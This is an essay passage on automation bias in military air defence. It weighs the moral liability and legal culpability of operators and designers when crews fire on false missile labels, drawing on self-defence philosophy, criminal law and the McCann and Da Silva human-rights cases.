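Taylor's simulation comes closest to mistaken self-defence. His subjects were experienced professionals who had a few seconds to respond to an apparent threat to themselves. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked and faced no danger, and the researchers acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures. Time pressure probably makes people rely more on what they have already heard, as Taylor argues. It also rules out some remedies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making users deliberate before they see a system's advice, since such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but a crew with a minute to act has little time to deliberate.

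Training could make real crews either more or less deferential to automated advice than civilians are. The West Point results suggest that officers can learn to treat such advice critically. But the Patriot crews had learned to trust the system and engage early, so a study of those crews might well have found more deference than among civilians. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people also make more errors of automation bias with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen months of correct labels may therefore be especially likely to accept a false one.

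The hardest feature of these experiments to transfer is the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the system examines. Half of the pictures in Holbrook's experiment showed enemies, and 40% of the items in Douer and Meyer's were defective. At that rate of defects, a red signal from the accurate system was right 82% of the time. If the same system watched a sky in which one track in a hundred was a missile, it would still detect 87% of the missiles, but it would also raise an alarm for 13% of the harmless tracks, and only about 6% of its alarms would be right. An operator who had learned to trust the alarm in an exercise full of missiles, where it was usually right, would be wrong about 94 times out of every 100 alarms if he trusted it here.

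## The moral position of a defender misled by a machine

Suppose an operator trained on such exercises fires in response to one of those 94 false alarms and kills a friendly crew. We can ask whether the shot was permissible and, if it wasn't, how far he is to blame. People can do wrong without deserving blame, so it helps to settle permissibility first.

### Three senses of "permissible"

Philosophers who write about mistakes often follow Derek Parfit in distinguishing three senses of "permissible". An act is permissible relative to the facts if it would be permissible for someone who knew everything relevant. It is permissible relative to the evidence if it would be permissible in the situation the agent's evidence suggests he is in, and permissible relative to his beliefs if it would be permissible in the situation he believes he is in.

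The Patriot crew's shot was impermissible relative to the facts, because the airmen in the Tornado threatened nobody. It was probably permissible relative to the crew's evidence, since the screen showed a missile and nothing they could see contradicted it. They believed the aircraft was a missile, so the shot was also permissible relative to their beliefs.

The verdict on the Gettysburg's shots is different. If Captain Hodges sincerely took the jets for cruise missiles, firing was permissible relative to his beliefs. But the investigators found the decision unreasonable given the information available to him, which amounts to finding it impermissible relative to the evidence. An operator could also fire at a real missile while believing, against the evidence, that it was a friendly aircraft. That would be wrong only relative to his beliefs, but it would reveal something appalling about him.

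Evidence seldom points to a single conclusion, so the evidence-relative test has to use probabilities. Let *p* be the probability, on the operator's evidence, that the track is a missile. Let *D* be the number of people who will die if it is a missile and he holds fire, and *A* the number aboard if it is a friendly aircraft. Finally, let *w* be the weight of killing an innocent person compared with failing to save one. A simple version of the test permits him to fire only if

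*p* × *D* > *w* × (1 − *p*) × *A*,

which means that *p* must be greater than *wA* / (*D* + *wA*).

In an invented example, a battery of ten people faces an object that may be a missile or a two-seat aircraft. If killing and failing to save weigh the same (*w* = 1), the operator may fire once the probability of a missile passes 1/6, or about 17%. If killing weighs five times as much (*w* = 5), he needs more than 50%. At that same weight, he needs more than 99% if the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard. Nobody knows the right value of *w*, but most philosophers would put it well above 1, because they think a defender may kill a bystander only for a much greater good.

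Unlike the label alone, the calculation accounts for what else the object could be. It also shows why the 6% alarm is so troubling, since firing on it would fail the test even with *w* at 1. Still, the relevant probability is the one the operator's own evidence supports. If nobody told him how rare missiles are outside exercises, he may have had good reason to put the probability far higher.

Philosophers disagree about whether an act that was permissible on the evidence was also justified. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, argues that if it would be wrong to shoot a man you knew to be harmless, it is unclear how your ignorance could justify shooting him. On his view, an operator who killed someone after reasonably trusting a false label is fully excused but not justified.

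The usual complaint against a standard based on facts is that nobody can follow it. The "practical" account of Helen Frowe, another philosopher of self-defence, is subjectivist about what a defender may do and objectivist about whether his target is liable to harm. Steinhoff replies in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"* that accounts based on facts can guide action. They might do so by giving the operator a reason to find out more. If he cares about not killing an innocent crew, and not only about acting reasonably on his evidence, he will want to know whether the label is right rather than stop once he has it.

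The case for judging a defender by his evidence is stronger when the question is which alternatives he had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hidden trapdoor through which a victim could have escaped his attacker. If the victim had no evidence that the trapdoor was there, its existence does not make his use of force unnecessary. The Patriot crew's equivalent alternative was to wait for the label to change, and they had no evidence that it would.

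### When a mistaken defender may himself be harmed

Suppose a pilot learns that a friendly battery is about to fire at her by mistake, and she can stop it only by killing the operator. Philosophers use such cases to examine how a defender's mistake affects his own rights. They ask whether the operator is liable to defensive harm, meaning that the pilot would not wrong him by inflicting it. Liability in this moral sense does not settle whether a court would convict him. It also differs from desert. McMahan explains that if a person deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even if everyone could live, but that being liable implies no such reason.

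The pilot is not liable on any of the main accounts, because she threatens nobody. Some theorists make an exception for people who culpably appear to pose a threat, such as a prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger. That exception might cover a pilot who switched off her IFF for fun, but it would not cover the Tornado's crew, who had checked their switches and had no warning of the fault.

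Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the best-known rights-based account. On her view the operator is liable because he will otherwise kill the pilot and has no right to do so, whatever his reasons and even if he is innocent. She says the same of a man who has been pushed off a cliff by a villain and will crush someone lying below. McMahan objects that a falling man can no more violate a right than a falling boulder can, since neither is exercising any control that morality could constrain. Thomson's defenders can reply that only moral agents have duties, and that the man, unlike the boulder, is a moral agent. On either view the software that produced the label violates nobody's rights. The operator is an easier case for Thomson than the falling man, because he chooses to fire.

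Jonathan Quong agrees that liability depends on rights, but he focuses on how the threatener treats them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view through two of McMahan's examples. In one, a conscientious driver's well-maintained car suffers a freak fault and veers towards a pedestrian. In the other, a frightened resident mistakes a harmless visitor for the visitor's twin brother, an escaped murderer, and attacks. Quong holds that the resident is liable but the driver is not, because the resident's attack is reasonable only on the assumption that the visitor has lost his right not to be killed. The driver makes no such assumption about the pedestrian, and the general practice of careful driving is justified despite its risks.

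This account treats two kinds of air-defence case differently, which its author may not have intended. An operator who fires at a supposed F-14 treats the people aboard as having lost their rights, as the resident does. An operator who fires at a supposed missile thinks nobody is aboard, so he makes no assumption about anyone's rights. He is more like the driver, and seems not to be liable. That is hard to accept, since both operators deliberately destroy an aircraft full of innocent people because they relied on a label. David Clark, whose criticism the encyclopedia reports, argues that a mistake about whether one is endangering anybody can also make a person liable, and the missile operator is a good example of such a mistake.

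On culpability accounts, which Kimberly Ferzan and others have defended, a person is liable only if he is to blame for the threat. An operator who reasonably trusted the label keeps all his rights, while one who ignored a known fault may lose some. But if the pilot may kill only people who are liable, she must let a blameless operator kill her, and most people find that too much to ask.

McMahan's responsibility account falls between Thomson's and the culpability view. It makes a person liable if he is morally responsible, through an objectively unjustified act, for a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to that harm. In *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, Otsuka (2013) states the account's central claim that responsibility for the threat makes a person liable even if he is not blameworthy. McMahan argues that the conscientious driver is liable because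 she chose to drive knowing that this posed a tiny risk to others. When that risk comes about, someone has to bear the harm, and it is fairer that she should bear it than the pedestrian.

McMahan contrasts her with a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. Pressing "send" will kill somebody, but making a phone call is not the kind of act that puts others at risk. The man could not have foreseen the danger, so he is neither responsible nor liable.

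The operator is much closer to the driver than to the caller, because he knows that launching a missile is extremely risky. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls such people minimally responsible threateners. They mistakenly believe, on good grounds, that a morally risky act will harm nobody wrongfully. McMahan concedes that the resident may come closest to escaping liability, because he might have had no way to discover the truth in the time available. But the resident, like anyone about to launch a missile, knows that he is posing a threat and so has to make sure that it is not an unjust one.

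Critics reply that this is a very weak basis for losing one's right to life. The caller could have imagined that his phone was rigged, so he and the driver differ only in how likely the danger was. A further objection, especially strong for soldiers, is that the driver freely took a risk, since she could have stayed at home, but some mistaken defenders have no such freedom. A parent who reasonably believes that a murderer is about to kill her child has to act, given her evidence. An operator whose orders oblige him to defend his unit, and whose screen shows a missile, is in the same position, so it is inaccurate to say that he gambled and lost.

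This objection seems right about the gamble, but it does not settle who should die. The pilot did not choose the risk that the operator's shot poses to her either. If one of them must bear the harm from the mistake, the fact that the operator is making it is still a reason, though a weak one, for him to bear it.

Even a liable operator does not lose all protection. Quong warns against confusing liability with all-things-considered moral permissibility. If the pilot can eject safely, she does not need to kill the operator, and he would have a real complaint against her if she did. McMahan thinks the victim of a blameless threat might also have to accept a minor injury to spare the other person's life. Vallentyne (2022), in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, considers attackers who are fully justified in falsely believing that they act permissibly, and requires that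 force against them reduce the harm from such intrusions. A bomb that destroyed the whole battery to save one pilot would hardly meet this requirement, and it would kill cooks and mechanics who had no part in the decision.

If the pilot does attack, the operator's false label becomes true, because her aircraft is now a threat to him. On McMahan's account he still may not fire at her, since a person may not defend himself against harm to which he is liable, but he has no way of knowing this. Another view, which Quong also holds, lets each person give some priority to his own life, even against someone who is not liable. On this view, if neither the pilot nor the operator is liable, both may fight to survive, but a stranger may not join either side.

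### The designer, and whether one must cause a threat to be liable for it

McMahan argues that people can be liable for harm that someone else carries out, so the engineer who wrote the false label's criteria might be liable despite aiming no weapon at anyone. McMahan imagines an official who supplied dishonest legal arguments for a policy of torture that others carry out. If an innocent prisoner could escape torture only by harming this official, she would not wrong him by doing so. But a murderer's mother is not liable for her son's crimes, even though he would not exist without her. McMahan does not say exactly which causal connections make a person responsible, but he requires that the person could have foreseen the risk.

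The engineer resembles the official. Her criteria are part of the operator's reason for firing, and anyone who writes broad criteria for recognising missiles can foresee that some friendly aircraft will meet them. But she differs from the official in an important way if she chose them in good faith because narrower ones would let real missiles through. Some philosophers hold that enabling others to do harm is easier to justify than doing it oneself. Combined with McMahan's principle that a justified act creates no liability, this could mean that the engineer, who had years to think, is immune, while the operator, who had a minute, is liable.

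Culpability accounts can reverse that result. McMahan describes a broad version that covers people whose past conduct makes them culpably responsible for a present threat. On this version, a careless engineer would be liable but a careful operator would not, which fits ordinary judgements of fault better. In practice, the question of using defensive force against the engineer hardly arises, because harming her years after she finished her work would not stop a missile. But the account still implies that, in real cases, her responsibility can equal or exceed the operator's even if she never touches a weapon.

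Another question is whether an engineer can be liable if her work did not contribute to the threat. Suppose two engineers at different firms write equally careless criteria. An army installs one firm's software, which labels a friendly aircraft a missile, and never uses the other's. McMahan insists that causal responsibility is a condition of liability, so on his view only the first engineer can be liable.

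Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, argues that this condition is a mistake. In his main example, six riflemen are about to execute a prisoner unjustly. Only two rifles have real bullets, and none of the men knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and shooting any one of the men will scare off the rest. If only the two with bullets are liable and the prisoner can't hit either, he must treat the other four as bystanders and let himself be killed. Christie finds this very hard to accept, since all six men made the same choice.

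He also argues against the idea that people who impose risks are gamblers who must accept their losses. A gambler knows what counts as losing and what he stands to lose. A driver or rifleman knows that he may cause a death, but not that causing it would cost him his moral rights, because whether it does is the point in dispute. The comparison could equally support the opposite conclusion, since we could say that each rifleman gambled on not turning out to be the prisoner's only available target.

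Failures to act raise a similar problem. Christie describes a senior officer who sees a junior wrongly preparing to execute a prisoner and chooses not to stop him. An officer at a battery might likewise know that a track is friendly and say nothing. Seth Lazar, another writer on the ethics of war, suggests counting such an omission as a cause when it breaches a duty. Christie answers that the breach of duty then explains the officer's responsibility without appeal to causation. He also imagines that a still more senior officer would have cancelled any order to stop. In that case the first officer's failure to intervene makes no difference to the outcome, but he hardly seems any less responsible.

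McMahan defends the causal condition with a variant of his driving case in which the runaway car heads for another careful driver instead of a pedestrian. Both drivers imposed the same risk by driving, but only one is now a threat. He thinks most people would allow the threatened driver to defend herself but would not allow the driver of the runaway car to strike first. If so, imposing a risk is not enough to make someone liable.

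Both arguments can be right about their own cases, because McMahan's drivers are blameless and Christie's riflemen and officers are not. Causing the threat may determine who is liable among equally innocent people, while serious culpability may be enough for liability even in someone who did not cause the threat. If so, a careful engineer whose software was never used is not liable. A reckless one may be, though Christie admits that he offers no account of how far such liability would extend. Once the danger has passed and we are only assigning blame, the case for treating the two careless engineers alike is even stronger.

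### What reliance on a system does to the conditions of blame

Blame depends on what a person could have known and done. On the usual account, which Devitt summarises in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), a person is responsible for a decision only if they have the autonomy, knowledge and capability to make it and can reasonably foresee its consequences. Coercion, or circumstances beyond their control that leave them incapable of deciding, can remove their responsibility. The paper opens with a demand by Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, that anyone who decides to use lethal force should have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, but a battery operator may have little of any of these.

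The machine's label gives the defender a conclusion without the grounds for it. If nobody had told the Patriot crew that the label already depended on the aircraft's IFF silence, they were not to blame for treating the silence as further evidence. If their training had covered this and they had forgotten, they would have less of an excuse.

A person is blameworthy for failing to check only if a check was available, would have been informative, and could have been made in time. The Vincennes's air-warfare adviser had a console in front of him, so his failure to check is harder to excuse than that of the Patriot crew, who could reach headquarters only by a relayed radio call.

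Lack of time excuses a person for not doing something only if he would have done it with more time. An operator who always fires when the system labels a track hostile, even with an hour to spare, can't plead that he had only a minute. A single shot usually can't prove what he would have done with more time, but his conduct in exercises may suggest it. If he queried doubtful tracks whenever he had time, lack of time probably explains why he didn't query this one.

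Training a soldier to trust a system affects his blame because it affects what he can reasonably believe. He may sensibly take an instructor's order to trust the software as indirect evidence that it tested well, since the people who gave the order could see trials and failure reports that he could not. He is relying on their judgement, so much of the blame for misplaced trust moves to them. This excuses him only in the conditions they had in mind, so it does not excuse an operator who can see that a data link is down and carries on as though he had been told this would never matter.

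An operator also needs to be able to refuse. He can nearly always decline to press the button, but if his evidence is that the people beside him will die unless he fires, it is misleading to describe him as free to choose. He is more answerable for firing on a recommendation that he may decline without penalty than on a label that his rules of engagement treat as sufficient grounds to fire. Commanders can also put pressure on crews without giving an order. If they reprimand crews for every delayed shot and never for skipping a query, crews will learn to skip queries rather than delay a shot.

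### Faults that come before the alarm

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may be unable to control the car at that moment, but we still blame him because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, applies the idea to machines that act without direct human control. She argues that people who delegate a task to such a machine remain responsible for what follows, even though they neither control the harm nor know of it when it occurs. She includes both the person who delegates on the spot and the people higher up who design, constrain and approve the system for that purpose.

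An operator who gets advice from a system still makes the decision himself, unless he has resolved to follow every label. In that case he has in effect delegated the decision, and we can ask whether he made that resolution carefully. Porter distinguishes whether a harm is attributable to someone from whether he deserves blame for it. In her view, those who delegate are blameworthy if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the system did not morally justify the risk.

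The Gettysburg engagement is the clearest of the three for tracing, because the investigators' criticism of Hodges covered the earlier weeks when the ship's IFF had been failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a simpler case, in which a victim destroys his own stun gun and can then stop an attacker only by shooting him dead. Most people would say he can't claim that killing was necessary. A captain who neglects his IFF similarly deprives himself of his means of telling friends from enemies.

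The comparison has limits. Daniel Schwartz extends the criticism to a victim who knowingly leaves his stun gun at home, but the criticism weakens as it becomes more burdensome to keep milder options available. A captain can insist on accurate fault reports with very little burden, but he can't take his ship out of a war because software across the fleet is defective. Jonas Haeg thinks that such past choices count against a defender only when the people threatening him are not culpable, and that even then they make his defence harder to justify but not always wrong. Friendly airmen threaten nobody, so they have at least as strong a claim that a crew should have preserved its means of recognising them.

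Tracing also requires that the person could have foreseen roughly this kind of harm when he made the earlier choice. Anyone who ignores a broken IFF system can foresee that someone might fire on a friend. A technician who postpones repairing a backup display, with no reason to think that anyone will rely on it, could not reasonably have foreseen this, even if the delay turns out to matter just as much.

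### Whether automation lowers or raises blame

The argument that automation lowers blame starts from how we treat other sources of information. Nobody blames a nurse for relying on a thermometer that had always been accurate until it failed. If a classification system has a better record than unaided operators, an operator who overrules it on a hunch will on average kill more people, so it would be unfair to blame one who follows it for doing what was most likely to save lives. He also can't find out many of the facts that bear on the system's reliability, whereas he can at least question a human lookout.

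The best reply to a defender who cites the system's good record is that the record may not show how reliable its missile alarms are. Where real missiles are rare, a system can label almost every track correctly even though most of its missile alarms are false. An operator who is about to fire needs to know how often those alarms have been correct in conditions like the ones he faces. The reply succeeds if he had that information or could easily have asked for it. If his superiors gave him only the overall accuracy, the reply is a criticism of them instead.

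The opposing argument is that automation can increase a defender's blame because it makes error measurable. A frightened householder doesn't know how often people like him are wrong. An operator who knows that one "missile" label in fifty belongs to a friendly aircraft can predict that always firing on that label will kill a friendly crew about once in every fifty engagements. He can't then call the deaths unforeseeable, and he knowingly imposes that risk on other people each time he fires.

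Someone defending the operator can answer that a person may foresee a risk without being wrong to take it, as surgeons do when they operate knowing their death rates. If unaided crews would make three such mistakes in fifty, the operator who follows the label is imposing less risk than he would without it, and nobody would think better of him for not knowing the error rate. He usually had no say in that rate either, because someone else chose how readily the system would classify an object as a missile. On Porter's account, those who put the system to use must show that its purpose justified the risk.

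This answer works for the general decision to rely on the system but less well for the individual shot, because someone who knows of an error rate ought to act on that knowledge when he can easily catch an error. If the operator knows that false labels mostly occur when aircraft descend towards a particular airfield, and he sees a track doing that, he has warning that the label may be false. If he has time to query it and fires without doing so, he acts worse than someone who takes the same shot having never heard of the problem. Automation lowers an operator's blame when he has no sign that the label is wrong, but it can raise his blame if he ignores such a sign.

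### The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an interface can put between a person and the consequences of his actions. The operator of a weapon sees a symbol, reads a recommendation and clicks. He does not see the people the weapon will kill on the screen, and he may come to regard the computer as the authority that made the decision. He may then feel less responsible than he is, and take less care than he would if he had to find and choose the target himself.

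The buffer concept is a reason not to blame the human too little. An operator may feel that he only confirmed what the computer had found, but that feeling does not show how much of the decision was his. Designers contribute to the error if they make a lethal decision feel like routine office work. The concept needs some care in air defence, because an operator who believes he is shooting at a missile has no human target to feel distant from. That belief stops him thinking of the victims, and displaying the false label more vividly would not make him think of them. The buffer is more dangerous when the label is "hostile aircraft" and he knows that he is about to kill.

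A moral buffer may partly excuse an operator who did not choose the interface and was not warned that it would dull his sense of what is at stake. The excuse is weaker for an experienced operator who understands this effect, because he has a reason to slow down when there is time.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite error, which is to blame the human nearest to a failure although he had limited control over the system's behaviour. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Keeping a person in the loop can therefore provide someone to blame, whether or not he could have prevented the failure.

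Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone is a warning against blaming the human too much, and especially against inferring control from position. The person who pressed the button may have been unable to stop the sequence that led to it. In the Patriot case, neither country's findings put the blame on the crew. The Vincennes comes closer to a crumple zone. Early on, the men were faulted and the machines cleared, which drew attention away from large screens that could not show altitude in real time. The loss of the Super Hornet is harder to classify. The Navy relieved the captain of a ship with a defective system, which fits the pattern, but its investigators also found real faults in his conduct and in that of people above him. He received most of the blame, but he was in a crumple zone only if it exceeded his real share.

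The same interface can make an operator seem either less or more responsible than he was. It may make him feel, before he fires, that the computer is deciding, while the record it leaves may show that he decided. To avoid overcorrecting for either error, an inquiry has to establish what he could see, what he could have checked and what he had reason to doubt, and ask the people who gave him the interface the same questions.

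## Legal standards for a mistaken belief that came from a machine

When an operator is tried for killing people because he believed an automated system's false label, the verdict depends largely on what the law requires of that belief. Some legal systems require only that he held it honestly. Others also require good grounds for it, and without them he may be guilty of a lesser offence or lose his defence altogether. The leading cases concern beliefs that people acquired from other people, so it is not obvious how they apply to a computer's label.

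### English law

Murder in England and Wales requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious harm. A defendant who meant to kill can plead self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove the plea beyond reasonable doubt. Under section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, jurors first decide what the defendant genuinely believed was happening, and then whether the force he used was reasonable in the circumstances as he believed them to be. Disproportionate force is not reasonable, but jurors should bear in mind that a defender may be unable to "weigh to a nicety" what he needs to do.

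A defendant may rely on a genuine belief even if it was unreasonably mistaken, unless he made the mistake because he had chosen to get drunk. Unreasonableness matters only as evidence, because the more far-fetched a belief is, the harder it is to accept that he held it. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* say that Parliament was clarifying the existing law, not changing it, so courts would judge a shooting that happened before the Act in much the same way.

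If an operator fires on a track labelled "hostile aircraft" and kills the crew of a friendly one, he needs to plead self-defence because he meant to kill. He has that defence if he honestly believed the label, however carelessly. An operator who fires on a track labelled "missile" may not need the defence against a murder charge, because he thinks nobody is aboard and so does not intend to kill or injure anyone. He could still be charged with manslaughter by gross negligence, which requires carelessness bad enough to be criminal.

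### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, judges and scholars, wrote the Model Penal Code as a pattern for state legislatures. It binds no court, though many states have adopted parts of it. *Model Penal Code section 3.04* allows a person to use force if he believes it is immediately necessary to protect himself against someone else's unlawful force. He may use deadly force only if he believes he faces death, serious injury or one of a few other grave harms. As in England, the belief does not have to be reasonable at this stage.

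Section 3.09 then limits this protection. A defender who was reckless or negligent in forming his belief, or in failing to learn something relevant to whether he was entitled to use force, cannot plead justification to an offence for which that degree of fault is enough. Under the Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but is not. In both cases, his conduct must depart grossly from what the law expects. A reckless killing is manslaughter, and a negligent one is negligent homicide, a less serious felony.

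An operator who had no reason to doubt a "hostile aircraft" label would not be guilty of any crime under these rules. If a fault light showed that the IFF was down and he carelessly failed to notice it, he could be guilty of negligent homicide. If he saw the light, realised the label might well be wrong and fired anyway, he could be guilty of manslaughter, even though he believed he was under attack. CALI's *Mistake Under the Model Penal Code*, a lesson for law students, connects these rules with the Code's wider aim of punishing people according to their personal culpability.

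American states have not all followed this scheme. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-310* explains that the drafters of Hawaii's code proposed a subjective standard like the Institute's, but the legislature introduced a "reasonable man" standard. Where the defence requires a reasonable belief, an honest but careless defender can lose the defence entirely and face a murder conviction. Under a jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts, however, jurors who find that a defendant honestly but unreasonably believed he had to use force may conclude that he acted recklessly, which would support a conviction for manslaughter rather than murder.

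The clause in section 3.09 on failing to acquire knowledge is particularly relevant to decision-support systems because it can cover conduct before the alarm. An operator who never asked at the start of his watch whether the IFF was working has failed to acquire knowledge that would matter later. English jurors considering self-defence, by contrast, look only at what the operator believed when he fired.

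### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute's rule on self-defence, Article 31(1)(c), protects people who act reasonably against an unlawful attack, but the drafters did not mention belief. Read literally, the article covers only people who were actually under attack, so a lawyer defending someone who made a reasonable mistake has to argue that acting "reasonably" includes acting on such a mistake.

Under Article 32, a mistake of fact can also exclude criminal responsibility, but only if it negates the mental element of the crime. This does little to help a householder who mistakes a visitor for a murderer, because he still intends to kill the person in front of him. An operator whose system mislabels a target has a much stronger case. The war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack civilians, which a crew that took an airliner for a missile or a fighter did not have.

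A mistake doesn't have to be reasonable to exclude criminal responsibility under the Rome Statute, since Article 32 contains no such condition and most crimes in the Statute require intent and knowledge. A crew could therefore be guilty of negligent homicide under the Model Penal Code without having committed any crime under the Statute. But the Statute covers only the most serious international crimes and leaves careless killing to national courts.

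### McCann: a suspicion passed on as a fact

On 6 March 1988, soldiers of the Special Air Service (SAS), a British special-forces unit, shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. Relatives took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, agents of the state may use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for a limited set of purposes, such as defending people from violence. The court's judgment, *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), describes in detail how the soldiers came to believe that they had to shoot.

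The authorities expected a car bomb at a changing-of-the-guard ceremony on 8 March. At a briefing the night before the shootings, intelligence officers thought it likely that the attackers would use a remote control. The police remembered hearing that they might use a timer. The soldiers left convinced that it would be a "button job", a bomb that a suspect could set off by pressing a hidden button. The briefing also covered the possibility that the suspects would first park an empty car to reserve a space, but the officers thought this unlikely.

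The next day Sean Savage parked a white Renault in the area where the guard assembled. He later met Daniel McCann and Mairead Farrell, and the three stood looking at the car. A bomb-disposal adviser known as Soldier G examined it from the outside for less than two minutes. He noticed only that the aerial was rusty although the car was fairly new. He later said he was not an expert in explosives or radio communications.

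Soldier G reported a "suspect car bomb", a technical term which meant, among other things, that he could not rule out a bomb. The police commissioner took this to mean a "possible" bomb, but the SAS attack commander, Soldier E, took it as confirmation. One of his men, Soldier D, recalled E telling him that there was a bomb in the car, and another, Soldier A, was "100 per cent" sure of it. The report reached the soldiers as a certainty, although nobody had found further evidence of a bomb.

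Soldiers A and B caught up with McCann and Farrell on foot. According to the soldiers, McCann's hand moved suddenly across his body and Farrell reached for her bag. The soldiers opened fire, fearing that the two were about to detonate a bomb. Two other soldiers shot Savage after he moved his arm towards his jacket pocket. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb. Their unit did have a large quantity of explosives, which the authorities later found in Spain.

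The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot. They held that force may be justified if it rests on an honest belief "perceived, for good reasons, to be valid at the time", even if the belief turns out to be wrong. Gibraltar's law also required reasonable grounds, according to the text of the judgment published by IHRDA, an African human-rights institute. An inquest jury in Gibraltar had found the killings lawful.

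The soldiers' actions therefore did not violate the Convention, but the Court held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated it. *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* (Tan, 1995) reports that the authorities had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence while using soldiers trained to shoot to kill. According to a summary by the legal database Lexploria, the judges also questioned why the police had let the suspects into Gibraltar if they expected them to bring a bomb. Statewatch's *Northern Ireland* adds that the authorities had a special duty to control the operation carefully because they sent soldiers trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

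The nine dissenting judges in *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (Ryssdal, Bernhardt and colleagues, 1995) thought the majority was relying on hindsight. That is a fair objection to some of the criticism. For example, it would have been risky to assume that the car was empty. But nobody needed hindsight to see that "suspect car bomb" did not mean "bomb", and Soldier E could have passed on the report in its original words.

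### Da Silva: an identification that nobody made

Two weeks after suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network in July 2005, four more bombs failed to go off. The police suspected Hussain Osman and linked him to a flat in Scotia Road. They planned to watch the building, follow anyone who came out and stop them once it was safe. Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian with no connection to the bombings, lived in another flat behind the same street door. When he left for work at 9.33 on 22 July, the specialist firearms team had not arrived, so surveillance officers followed him onto a bus.

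The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016) shows how the identification of Jean Charles de Menezes changed. The surveillance team first described him as "a good possible likeness" of the suspect and within minutes as "not identical". They continued to log him as an unidentified male. When the control room asked for the likelihood that he was the suspect as a percentage, they said it was impossible to give one, but that they thought he was.

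Those in the control room nevertheless seem to have believed that they had positively identified Osman. The leader of the firearms team remembered hearing over the radio that it was "definitely our man". Two surveillance officers thought he was the wrong man, but their view never reached Cressida Dick, the commander in charge. She ordered the firearms team to "stop" him, by which she meant detain him. The team had just come from briefings about "deadly and determined" bombers. They ran into Stockwell underground station, where a surveillance officer pushed de Menezes back into his seat on a train, and two of the team shot him in the head.

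Prosecutors charged no individual. They would have had to prove that the two officers did not honestly believe they faced a lethal threat. Both officers had described a bulky jacket, whereas security cameras showed a thin denim one. The prosecutor thought that even proof that they had lied about this would not be enough. The Independent Police Complaints Commission had also suggested considering whether the officers were grossly negligent in concluding that the man they shot was a bomber. The prosecutor answered that he could not charge manslaughter either, because he could not disprove genuine self-defence. On that view, an honest belief protects a shooter from a manslaughter charge even if he was grossly negligent in forming it.

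The senior officers were not prosecuted, for a different reason. The coroner at the inquest explained that gross negligence manslaughter requires a duty of care, a breach of it, a more than minimal contribution to the death, and carelessness that counts as gross. The prosecution must prove all four against an individual officer and cannot add together the failings of several. A jury did convict the police force, as an employer, of a health-and-safety offence, but added that Dick bore no personal culpability. The judge fined the force £175,000 and ordered it to pay £385,000 in costs.

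The coroner did not let the inquest jury consider a verdict of unlawful killing. The jurors chose an open verdict over one of lawful killing and rejected parts of the police account. They found that de Menezes had not moved towards the firearms officers, and that one of the two officers who shot him had not shouted "armed police", although he claimed he had.

Patricia Armani Da Silva, a cousin of de Menezes, argued that the English test had kept investigators from properly examining whether the officers' belief was reasonable. The European Court of Human Rights rejected her claim by thirteen votes to four. The majority held that a court should judge "good reasons" for a belief from the shooter's position, and that such reasons mainly help to show whether he held the belief honestly. They noted that the Court had never found a violation where someone honestly believed force was necessary but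 lacked good reasons.

Three of the dissenting judges thought that a shooter had to meet two separate conditions, an honest belief and good reasons for it. They warned that the majority's approach could make police officers immune from criminal liability for killings caused by gross negligence. Their reading of the words in McCann is the more natural one, though the majority could cite the outcomes of the Court's own cases.

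### From a briefing to a label

The main principle that carries over from these cases is that a court judges the shooter on the information he received, even if someone else got it wrong. Doubt can also be lost in both settings. The word "suspect" dropped out of Soldier G's report as it passed from person to person. Classification software can remove doubt in a single step, when it compares a track with its criteria and displays one word, so a crew that reads "missile" cannot tell whether the track met the criteria easily or only just.

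Designers could display a probability instead, but this would change the operator's legal position. The surveillance officers in London refused to give a percentage, whereas software can always produce one. An operator who sees "missile, 70%" on the screen can hardly claim to have been certain. English law would still let him rely on his belief, but he would have believed only that there was a 70% chance of a missile. A jury would have to decide whether firing was a reasonable response to that risk, and section 76 sets no probability threshold.

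The majority's criticism of the planning in McCann arguably applies with more force to a label from a classification system than to an intelligence report. Intelligence officers assess a particular plot once, from fragmentary information, whereas engineers can test a classification system thousands of times before anyone relies on it. An army can learn from those tests what mistakes to expect in use, and if it ignores the results, it cannot object that it is being judged in hindsight.

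Other features of the cases do not apply to a battery crew. The soldiers in Gibraltar and the officers in London could see the people they shot, so courts could compare what the shooters had been told with what they saw, such as a hand moving towards a pocket or a man in a thin jacket. A battery crew usually has no such view of its target. This makes the crew's trust in the label easier to understand, but it also means that the "good reasons" for the shot must come almost entirely from the label. Both shootings also took place during peacetime arrest operations, which the Convention regulates more strictly than combat.

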